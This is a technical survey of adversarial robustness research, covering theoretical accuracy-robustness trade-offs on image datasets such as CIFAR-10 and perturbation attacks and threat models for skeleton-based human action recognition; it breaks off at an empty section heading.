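More training images have reduced the drop in clean accuracy caused by robust training on CIFAR-10, but measurements of trained networks cannot show whether the drop could reach zero. There may be no classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on such data, in which case better training would not help. Or such classifiers may exist, but current methods fail to find them with the images available. Researchers have proved theorems supporting each view, under different assumptions about the data.

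### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one fairly reliable feature and d weak ones:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The other features are independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

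A single weak feature hardly predicts the label if η is small, but the sign of the average of all d weak features is correct with probability Φ(η√d). With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this probability is Φ(3), or 99.9%. The reliable feature alone gives 95% accuracy if p = 0.95. The weak features are the useful but non-robust kind that Ilyas and colleagues later looked for in photographs.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves the features' mean from ηy to −ηy, so they have exactly the distribution of the other class. The attacker cannot reverse x₁, because that would take a change of 2.

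To see what this does to an arbitrary classifier, let e_R be its error rate on unmodified inputs whose reliable feature is right, and e_W its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong, each averaged over the two classes. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

p·e_R + (1 − p)·e_W ≤ δ.

After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is right looks just like an unmodified input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier still gives the original label only if it would have misclassified that opposite-class input, which happens at rate e_W. By the same reasoning, it gives the original label to attacked inputs with a wrong reliable feature at rate e_R. Therefore

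accuracy under this attack = p·e_W + (1 − p)·e_R.

Since p is at least 1/2, the right-hand side is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, so

adversarial accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Upper bound on adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, with a slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

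The bound holds for every classifier, however complex, and for any amount of training data. The attacker in the proof needs to know only the true label and makes the same change whichever classifier it attacks.

The result depends on three assumptions about the data and the attack. The reliable feature must be imperfect, because with p = 1 a classifier could use it alone and achieve perfect clean and adversarial accuracy. The budget must be at least 2η, so that the attacker can make one class's weak features look like the other's. The true label must also stay the same after the attack, which is the most debatable assumption. In the example with 10,000 weak features, someone who knew the distribution and saw a typical attacked input would judge the opposite label to be over a million times more likely than the original one. Calling that judgement an error assumes that the weak features do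 not determine the true label. For photographs, the corresponding assumption is that an attack leaves the visible content unchanged.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.20% without adversarial training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.31% without adversarial training and 99.36% with a training budget of 0.1. The growing loss on CIFAR-10 is what the model would predict if larger budgets let the attacker reverse more of the useful features, but other explanations are possible. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still call the trade-off persistent, but describe the theorem as a result about certain data distributions.

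### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes are too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict. They call a dataset r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a classifier can assign each input to the class of the nearest possible example. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction does not change. This classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% adversarial accuracy for every budget below r.

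In four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
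| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that were very noisy or appeared twice with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance is 54/255, which is enough separation for budgets of up to 27/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not intrinsic to image classification.

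They also show that standard architectures can represent a suitable classifier, at least for the images in the dataset. When they included the test images in training, a WideResNet reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This rules out the explanation that the architecture is too limited to fit these images robustly, though it doesn't measure how the network would do on new images.

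The theorem applies to all the images a class could contain, whereas the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect very close images from different classes to be too rare to affect test results. The difference matters more than they suggest, because two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if even one colour value differs a lot. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, the smallest distance between inputs with opposite labels would almost certainly exceed 4, while twice the attacker's budget is 0.12. The sample would pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the distribution the sample came from.

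A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they labelled the CIFAR-10 images at random, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still twice the required 0.062. Random labels therefore pass the test too, although no classifier could predict them for new images better than chance.

Even if a perfect classifier exists, training still has to find it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, but a learner has only the training images, and the separation between classes does not determine how to label the large spaces between those images. On CIFAR-10, distances to the training images are a poor guide to an image's class. The average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random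 ones, so a test image is hardly any farther from other classes than from images in general.

Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had about 93% adversarial accuracy on its training images but only 43.51% on test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An undefended network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and all these figures come from single training runs and a ten-step attack. But clean and adversarial accuracy could not have risen together on SVHN if the network without dropout had already reached a limit set by the data.

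### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task on which accuracy and robustness do not conflict, but robustness takes more examples to learn. Each input with label y = ±1 is yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The d-dimensional vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. A linear classifier with weights θ would have high clean and adversarial accuracy, but the learner has to estimate θ from examples, for instance by averaging y·x over n of them.

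With one example, each estimated weight is the true weight plus noise. On an unmodified input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel. An attacker prevents this by moving each coordinate against its estimated weight, so the errors add up. With d = 10,000, σ = 3, coordinates of θ equal to ±1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, a classifier learned from one example has almost 100% clean accuracy and about 0.3% adversarial accuracy. Averaging four examples raises adversarial accuracy above 99.9%.

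Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps one example sufficient for 99% clean accuracy. For budgets that are neither tiny nor larger than 1/4, they prove that a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

is enough for 99% adversarial accuracy. They also prove that no learning algorithm can manage with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. Below that number, expected adversarial accuracy is at most slightly above 50%, which a classifier can get by giving every input the same label.

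The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, because the rounding removes small changes. MNIST is close to this model, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy information. This may partly explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy so much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

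Learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one, even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a lower bound for learning robust linear classifiers that holds when a linear boundary separates the classes by a margin. In the same setting, the number of examples needed for clean accuracy does not depend on the dimension.

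### How correct extra examples can lower clean accuracy

The need for more data explains low adversarial accuracy, but not why robust training would reduce a network's accuracy on unmodified images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this reduction can occur even when a perfect robust predictor exists and every training label is correct.

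Their simplest example is a regression task with three input coordinates. The true function is x₁ + x₃, so its coefficients are (1, 0, 1). The learner starts with one training input, (0, 0, 1), and its correct value, 1. Many linear functions fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest coefficients, (0, 0, 1). It then gets a second input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). The first coefficient has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong by ½.

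Whether the extra example helps overall depends on which coordinates vary most in the test data. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to

(½)² × 1 + (½)² × 10 = 2.75.

With a third suitable example, the learner would recover the true function exactly and the harm would disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that adversarial training can cause similar harm, because a large network has many ways to fit both the training images and their altered versions, and training may settle on one that is less accurate on other images.

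If this account is right, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 and suggest that the drop would disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it once they added enough images. The two trends are compatible if they occur at different dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the drop first grows and then shrinks as training data are added.

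Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large collection of extra images, and a second network is then robustly trained on both those images and the original training set. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method's clean error is never higher than that of ordinary training, and its error under attack equals its clean error.

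On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy shrank but did not disappear. The figures below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack. The 500,000 extra images are unlabelled and come from another collection.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
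| Adversarial, with self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, provided that the undefended reference is also trained on them. Comparing the self-trained network with the ordinary one in the first row would give a drop of 3.4 points, which understates the loss.

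Whether clean accuracy falls also depends on the kind of change a network is trained to resist. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it further to 95.8%. Rotated and shifted versions of a photograph resemble other photographs the network may be given, which could explain why training on them helps.

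Wang, Ye and colleagues, who proposed RAAT, extend the Schmidt model to unlabelled data. They argue that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between clean and robust learning. Their theorem, like the one for self-training, applies to a simplified task.

### How far robustness moves the ideal boundary

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) determine how much the best robust classifier differs from the most accurate one in tasks with two classes, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier. The Bayes classifier always chooses the more probable class, so it has the highest possible clean accuracy. They compare the region A₀, in which the Bayes classifier predicts "class 1", with the corresponding region A_ε of a classifier that minimises error under attacks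 of size ε.

Morris and colleagues measure the difference between the two regions with the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that

- distance ≤ C₀√ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners but is not too irregular (locally Lipschitz)
- distance ≤ C₁ε if the boundary is also smooth, in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm.

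The constants depend on the data but not on ε. The theorem requires that inputs can occur everywhere, that the classes have continuous probability densities, and that the difference between these densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Examples in the paper indicate that neither power of ε can be improved in general.

An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, which is too large to be useful when colour values run from 0 to 1. The new bounds are proportional to √ε, which is 0.18, or ε, which is 0.03, but the constants that multiply these values may be large. In the smooth case, C₁ can grow in proportion to the dimension.

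Morris and colleagues call this distance "geometric accuracy", although it is not a test score. A small distance can mean a small or a large loss of clean accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. Moving the boundary by 0.1 from its best position lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.12 percentage points. But in the earlier example with 3,072 faint pixels, almost every input is within 8/255 of the boundary in ℓ∞ distance, so moving the boundary by that much could change the predicted label of nearly every input in a class.

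The theorem is consistent with the bound of Tsipras and colleagues because it describes what happens on a fixed task as the budget shrinks towards zero, while their bound applies when the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. The proof of their bound covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues present the bound as a result about linear classifiers and suggest that more flexible ones avoid the problem.

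The theorem also extends to finite training sets if the number of examples is at least of order ε^(−Cd), where d is the input dimension, for some C between 3/2 and 3. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so with ε = 8/255 even C = 3/2 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits, while the dataset has only 50,000 training images. The finite-data version is informative for tasks with a few dimensions but provides no guarantee for photographs.

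### Whether 100% adversarial accuracy is a sensible target

All these theorems assume that an altered image should keep its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues questioned this assumption. Their scaling formulas predict a ceiling near 90% for adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, assuming an unlimited supply of synthetic training images that match the quality of real ones perfectly. Reaching human performance would take a billion times more computation, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

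Bartoldson and colleagues predicted this ceiling from formulas fitted to WideResNets trained with TRADES at β = 5, and a different architecture or training method could have a different ceiling. The formulas predict the network's loss, and converting that to accuracy adds uncertainty.

People in Bartoldson and colleagues' labelling study did about as well as the predicted ceiling, which is a separate reason to doubt that 100% adversarial accuracy is achievable. AutoAttack had changed one picture of a horse so much that people no longer agreed it showed a horse. Such cases may become more common as networks improve. The researchers cite earlier work in which images from attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than those from attacks on ordinary networks. An attack can fool a network that ignores faint patterns only by altering features that people also use.

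The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that a classifier could still get 100% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, since no test image is close enough to a training image of another class for both to be altered into the same image. But it would have to keep the original label even on altered images that no longer clearly show that class, such as the 727 out of 10,000 identified in the labelling study. A classifier that rejected the original label on all 727 would score at most 92.73% on that set. This maximum would differ for other sets, because an attack on a different network would produce different images. Still, near the top of the scale, a higher score at this budget need not mean that a classifier sees images more as people do. Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the attacks so that they produce only images that still fit their labels. A smaller budget would also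 reduce the problem, but it would test the classifier against a weaker attacker.

This kind of ceiling makes some robustness gap unavoidable for a classifier that agrees with people, but it does not imply any loss of clean accuracy. The classifier could label every unmodified image correctly and change its answer only when the altered image shows something else. Adversarial training might still lower clean accuracy, because it teaches the network to call an altered picture a horse even when it no longer looks like one. Training only on altered images that people still recognise would test whether this explains part of the loss.

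## What counts as a small change to a human movement

Adversarial accuracy also applies to data other than photographs, but it requires a set of allowed changes. Researchers have not agreed on one for human movement. In skeleton-based action recognition, a classifier receives the positions of a person's joints over time and names the action, such as "kicking" or "drinking water". Skeletons take less storage than video and leave out the lighting, clothing and background that can mislead a video classifier.

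We write qᵢ(t) for the three-dimensional position of joint i in frame t. The most common recordings come from Microsoft's Kinect depth camera, whose second version tracks 25 joints connected by 24 bones. A 60-frame clip then has 60 × 25 × 3 = 4,500 numbers, somewhat more than a CIFAR-10 image.

### The networks and the recordings

Many recognisers are graph networks. ST-GCN, a spatial-temporal graph convolutional network from 2018, treats each joint as a node and each bone as a link, and also links each joint to itself in neighbouring frames. Every layer updates its description of a joint using the joints linked to it, so after several layers the description of the wrist reflects how the whole arm has moved over a stretch of time. The network then pools the descriptions of all joints and frames and scores each action. A later network, 2s-AGCN, also learns links from the data between joints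 that no bone connects, such as hand and face in "wiping face". Newer models such as SkateFormer are transformers, which learn which joints and frames to relate to one another.

NTU RGB+D, or NTU 60, has 56,880 clips of 60 actions by 40 people. NTU 120 adds 57,600 clips and 60 new actions. HDM05 is much smaller, with 2,337 sequences by five performers. Researchers usually merge its 130 classes into about 65.

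Clean accuracy on these datasets is high but depends on how researchers split them into training and test sets. In *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) cite 95.1% for 2s-AGCN on NTU 60 when the training and test clips come from different camera views, and 88.5% when they come from different people. In *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) trained ST-GCN to 86.1% on HDM05 and another network, SGN, to 96.1%. Their test set held a tenth of the data, about 230 sequences, so sampling error alone is one to two points.

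### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

Consider two ways of altering the same recording. One moves the whole body 1 cm to the right in every frame. The other moves it 1 cm to the right in even-numbered frames and 1 cm to the left in odd-numbered ones. Each coordinate changes by the same absolute amount in both cases, so the two changes have equal size under every ℓp norm. The first is almost invisible, while the second makes the figure shake violently. The acceleration of a joint is approximately

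aᵢ(t) = qᵢ(t + 1) − 2qᵢ(t) + qᵢ(t − 1),

and the shaking changes it by 4 cm per frame squared. At the Kinect's 30 frames per second, that is 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times the acceleration of gravity.

A norm of the joint displacements can also be the same whether or not a bone changes length. If the elbow and wrist each move 1 cm away from the other along a 25 cm forearm, the forearm grows by 8%, but if both move 1 cm in the same direction, its length stays the same.

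Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, conclude that for skeletal motion, the size of a perturbation is not a reliable measure of whether people will notice it. They point out that a skeleton usually has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom in each frame, whereas an image has thousands. People can easily see a single joint jump or a single frame out of line with its neighbours, while a few altered pixels can go unnoticed in the texture of a photograph.

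### Limits on bones, angles and speed

Zheng and colleagues replace the norm with limits based on the body. They want the altered motion to pass a human inspection and also to be something a person could perform in front of a camera. Their first limit concerns bone length. If p(i) is the joint at the other end of the bone from joint i, then

Bᵢ(t) = ‖qᵢ(t) − q_p(i)(t)‖ and |B′ᵢ(t) − Bᵢ(t)| / Bᵢ(t) ≤ ε_L,

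where the prime marks the altered motion. They usually set ε_L between 1% and 3%, because the recordings themselves contain measurement errors and bone lengths vary slightly from frame to frame.

The second limit keeps each joint angle within 0.1 to 0.2 radians, or about 6 to 12 degrees, of its original value. The exact angle is awkward to compute during an attack because its gradient becomes extremely large when a limb is nearly straight. Zheng and colleagues therefore use an approximate upper bound. If one end of a bone moves, the angle changes by roughly

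Δθ ≈ ‖q′ᵢ(t) − qᵢ(t)‖ / (length of the bone),

and they add up these contributions for the three joints that define the angle.

The third limit restricts the change in speed, with speed measured as the distance a joint travels between frames:

Sᵢ(t) = ‖qᵢ(t + 1) − qᵢ(t)‖ and |S′ᵢ(t) − Sᵢ(t)| / Sᵢ(t) ≤ ε_S,

where ε_S is at most about 10%.

With limits like these, adversarial accuracy can keep its meaning. Let A(x) be the set of altered motions that satisfy all the limits for the recording x. Then

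adversarial accuracy = P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)].

The limits are still imperfect substitutes for what people see. Moving a whole arm sideways by 1 cm changes no angles, but with bones 25 cm long the angle bound is at least 0.04 radians for each of the three joints, or 0.12 in total, which already exceeds the stricter limit. The speed limit, by contrast, can be too lenient because it ignores direction. If a person walks towards the camera at 5 cm per frame, or 1.5 metres per second, adding the sideways shaking described above makes each joint travel √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 cm per frame. This is an increase of only about 8%, so the shaking stays within the limit.

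Zheng and colleagues attacked 2s-AGCN and HCN, a convolutional network, with full access to both. They searched for changes that would fool the network, with a weighted penalty for exceeding the limits. The results below are for untargeted attacks on NTU 60, divided by camera view.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Penalty weight | Success rate | Average bone-length change | Average angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
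| HCN | 91.1% | 0.1 | 100% | 2.64% | 7.6° |
| HCN | 91.1% | 1 | 100% | 1.92% | 5.7° |
| HCN | 91.1% | 10 | 92.8% | 1.50% | 4.9° |
| 2s-AGCN | 95.1% | 0.1 | 100% | 2.17% | 6.4° |
| 2s-AGCN | 95.1% | 1 | 100% | 1.70% | 5.4° |
| 2s-AGCN | 95.1% | 10 | 99.0% | 1.37% | 4.8° |

A success rate of 100% means an adversarial accuracy of zero under this attack. At the highest penalty weight, HCN's adversarial accuracy is 6.6% if the success rate counts only motions that HCN first labelled correctly, or 7.2% if it counts every wrong answer. For 2s-AGCN, adversarial accuracy is about 1% either way.

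Unlike a fixed budget, a penalty does not guarantee that such figures are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy. An average bone-length change of 1.92% can include bones that changed by more than 3%. A motion that fools the network only by breaking a limit does not belong in A(x), and counting it as a successful attack would make the network look less robust than it is. Zheng and colleagues report almost no violations, so this error is probably small, but checking every altered motion against the limits and discarding those that fail would remove it.

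### Penalising unnatural motion and asking people

SMART, the attack by Wang, He and colleagues, has no fixed limits. It minimises a weighted sum of a classification loss and a measure of how unnatural the change looks:

distortion = 0.7 × (bone-length term) + 0.3 × [0.6 × (position term) + 0.4 × (acceleration term)].

Each term is the squared difference between the original and altered motion. In the earlier example, with 1 cm as the unit, the steady shift of the whole body has a penalty of 0.3 × 0.6 × 1² = 0.18 per coordinate. The shaking has the same 0.18 penalty for position, plus 0.3 × 0.4 × 4² = 1.92 for acceleration. Its total penalty is about twelve times as large, although the two changes are the same size under every ℓp norm.

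The acceleration term compares the altered motion with the original, because rewarding smoothness alone would flatten energetic movements such as jumps. Wang, He and colleagues also tried adding higher derivatives of position. Adding the fourth derivative helped slightly, but including consecutive derivatives constrained the search too tightly.

The attacks targeted five networks on HDM05, NTU 60 and MHAD, which has 659 sequences covering 11 actions. The success rates include only motions that the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

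| Network | HDM05 | MHAD | NTU 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 100% | 100% | 99.56% |
| ST-GCN | 99.57% | 99.96% | 100% |
| AS-GCN | 99.36% | 92.84% | 97.43% |
| DGNN | 96.09% | 94.46% | 92.51% |
| 2s-AGCN | 99.18% | 95.97% | 100% |

The paper lists no clean accuracies, but adversarial accuracy cannot exceed the share of correctly labelled motions that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The highest such limit in the table is 7.5%, for DGNN on NTU 60.

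These rates mean little without evidence of how the altered motions look, because a penalty can always be outweighed. Wang, He and colleagues recruited 41 people for three tests on HDM05 and MHAD. They left out NTU 60, whose original recordings already jitter.

One test checked whether the attack had changed the action. People watched an altered motion and chose between its original label and the label the network now gave it. They picked the original 93.3% of the time overall and 86.8% on HDM05. Some of the other answers may come from similar actions that people would confuse even without the attack, so the test probably overstates how often the attack changed the action.

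In another test, people judged which of two altered motions looked more natural. They preferred SMART to versions that penalised only displacement, or displacement and one other term. Adding only an acceleration term to the displacement penalty made the motions look more natural, but adding only a bone-length term gave the least natural motions of all. SMART's joint displacements were generally larger than those of the displacement-only version. People judged these larger changes more natural because they fitted the movement better, which is the clearest evidence in these papers against using a norm to measure visibility.

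The strictest test showed people an original motion beside a second one and asked whether the second had been changed. In 81.9% of the trials with altered motions, they saw no difference. Wang, He and colleagues ran the same test on motions from two other attacks, IAA and CIASA, after adjusting these to have similar success rates. The results for HDM05 are:

| Network | Success rate: SMART, IAA, CIASA | Change unnoticed: SMART, IAA, CIASA |
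|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 100%, 98.12%, 98.75% | 42.22%, 36.67%, 32.22% |
| ST-GCN | 99.57%, 99.57%, 99.56% | 90.00%, 87.5%, 90.00% |
| 2s-AGCN | 99.18%, 98.77%, 98.98% | 80.83%, 35.33%, 49.33% |

On 2s-AGCN, the three attacks' success rates are within half a percentage point of each other, but people overlooked SMART's changes more than twice as often as IAA's. Against HRNN, SMART succeeded every time, yet people noticed more than half of the changes. If the threat model allows only changes that people miss, HRNN may be considerably more robust than SMART's 100% success rate suggests. Each experiment used only 30 motions per attack, so small differences in the last column are not meaningful.

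### Changing only the lengths of bones

Tanaka and colleagues allow exactly what Zheng and colleagues restrict most. Their attack multiplies the length of each bone by a factor β that stays the same throughout the recording. Starting from the base of the spine, which does not move, each joint j takes its new position from its neighbour i:

q′ⱼ(t) = βᵢⱼ(qⱼ(t) − qᵢ(t)) + q′ᵢ(t), with 1 − ε ≤ βᵢⱼ ≤ 1 + ε.

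The attacker controls only one scale factor per bone, which makes 24 on NTU 60 and 30 on HDM05. Every bone keeps its direction, so every joint angle stays the same. The scale factors do not vary over time, so the motion also stays smooth. The attack changes the person's apparent build. With ε = 0.1, a 25 cm forearm can measure anything from 22.5 to 27.5 cm.

This threat model has a real budget in an easily understood unit, and it also suggests a different kind of attacker. Tanaka and colleagues argue that it is almost infeasible to perform a motion with every joint displaced exactly as an attack requires, but that loose clothing or an artificial arm extension could make a camera misjudge bone lengths. They did not need the change to be small by the standard of Zheng and colleagues, whose tolerance of 1% to 3% would exclude most of it.

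The attack was 50-step PGD on motions that the network had labelled correctly, so its success rate converts directly to adversarial accuracy. On HDM05, it fooled ST-GCN more than 70% of the time at ε = 0.1 and more than 90% at ε = 0.2. Clean accuracy was 86.1%, so adversarial accuracy is below 0.861 × 0.30 = 25.8% at the smaller budget and below 8.6% at the larger one.

ST-GCN was much harder to fool on NTU 60. The attack's success rate was just over 10% at ε = 0.1 and just over 20% at ε = 0.2, so the network kept nearly 90% and 80% of its clean accuracy. The attack succeeded more than half the time only when bones could shrink or grow by half. ST-GCN was possibly harder to fool on NTU 60 because the training data include 20 of the 40 performers when the dataset is divided by person, while the HDM05 training data include only five people. The datasets also differ in size and recording method,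 so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of body shape.

The lower success on NTU 60 is consistent with the rates near 100% that Zheng and colleagues and Wang, He and colleagues report for other attacks, because those attacks can move every joint in every frame and so control thousands of numbers. ST-GCN can be fairly robust to changes in bone length but hardly robust at all to small displacements that vary over time, much as an image classifier can resist ℓ∞ changes but not ℓ1 changes.

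### Attacks that see only the label

BASAR, which several of the SMART researchers published in 2021, uses only the label the network predicts and needs no access to the network's internals. It searches at random for a motion that the network mislabels and moves each candidate towards the set of natural human motions. Under its definition of an acceptable change, the altered motion should therefore stay close to the original and look like something a body could do.

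Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare BASAR with their own label-only attack, ISAAC-K, in *Bones of Contention*. To save queries, ISAAC-K changes only the joints that matter most to the prediction, 18 of the 25 on NTU data. It lets bones change by up to 10% and makes the displacements in neighbouring frames point in similar directions. Cao and colleagues tested both attacks on ten networks, using 500 motions from each dataset and at most 2,000 queries per motion.

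This comparison used a version of BASAR converted from an ℓ2 to an ℓ∞ measure, and people rated its motions as much less natural than the original's. The results are therefore for a modified attack that lost some of the naturalness BASAR was designed to preserve. This version succeeded on 60% to 97% of three-dimensional motions from NTU 60, depending on the network, and ISAAC-K succeeded on 88% to 100%.

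The gap was widest for SkateFormer on NW-UCLA, a smaller dataset with ten actions, where its clean accuracy was 94.8%. The modified BASAR succeeded on 14% of the motions and ISAAC-K on 97%. If both rates refer to motions that SkateFormer first labelled correctly, a researcher would estimate its adversarial accuracy at 81.5% using only the modified BASAR and at 2.8% using ISAAC-K. As with images, an attack may fail only because its search is too weak, but these two attacks also change the motions in different ways.

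Cao and colleagues asked 80 people to judge the altered motions. When they chose a label for an altered motion, 92.5% chose the original label. Altered and original motions received similar ratings for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value was 0.08, above the 0.05 threshold, so the study did not establish a difference in ratings, but it did not show that there is none. When people saw an original and an altered motion together and had to pick the real one, 32.19% chose correctly. People who could see no difference should be right about half the time, so a rate this low suggests that they did see a difference and often preferred the altered version. Cao and colleagues instead interpret the below-chance rate as a sign that the attack confuses people.

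Cao and colleagues set the ISAAC-K budget at 0.4 under the ℓ∞ norm because the altered motions looked clearly unnatural above it. If coordinates ran from 0 to 1, as they often do in such systems, a joint could move by two-fifths of the whole range, which people would almost certainly notice. The budget probably refers to some other scale, and it would be easier to interpret in centimetres or as a share of body height.

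A second attack in *Bones of Contention*, ISAAC-N, does not keep the change small. It replaces the lower half of the body with a sitting, crouching or kneeling posture, on the reasoning that a person who drinks water while kneeling is still drinking water. Its simplest form makes no queries to the network and uses no knowledge of it. On NTU 120, this form fooled ST-GCN on 5% to 7% of motions and MS-G3D, another graph network, on between 33% and 37%, depending on the posture.

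These changes are enormous under any norm, but for many actions they leave the true label unchanged. They exceed every budget considered so far, and a network can pass a test with small displacements and still fail on them. The rates need to be interpreted with some caution, because Cao and colleagues drew the 500 motions at random from a dataset in which most, but not all, actions involve the upper body. Replacing a kicking person's legs with those of someone sitting changes the action, so a new label is not a mistake.

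### Transfer attacks and the TASAR benchmark

In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025) study transfer attacks by someone who cannot query the target. The attacker prepares the altered motions on another network, called the surrogate. Their benchmark covers seven recognisers, ten attack methods, three datasets (NTU 60, NTU 120 and HDM05) and two defences. They gave every attack 200 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 in the main comparison.

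With full access to the network, the best attacks within this budget succeeded 100% of the time on NTU 60 against ST-GCN and MS-G3D, and 99.75% of the time against CTR-GCN, another graph network. Altered motions were far less effective against networks other than the one they were made for. Zheng and colleagues had already seen this when they transferred motions between two HCN networks, where only about 25% succeeded.

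Diao and colleagues trace the problem to the surrogate's loss, which changes much more abruptly than an image classifier's when the network's weights change slightly. A motion that exploits such a sharp feature of one network is unlikely to fool another. Their attack, also called TASAR, smooths the loss by averaging over many slightly different versions of a small added component. It also accounts for how each frame depends on earlier ones. Its average transfer success over NTU 60 and NTU 120 was 35.5%, compared with about 27% for the best attack adapted from images and 12% for SMART.

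SMART had done much better in its own paper, where motions made to fool 2s-AGCN also fooled three of four other networks about 98% of the time. The fixed budget of 0.01 may explain part of the difference, since SMART was designed to make larger changes where they fit the movement. Using the same budget for every attack makes the comparison uniform, but it also brings back the measure that SMART was meant to replace.

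### Whether the most accurate recognisers are the hardest to attack

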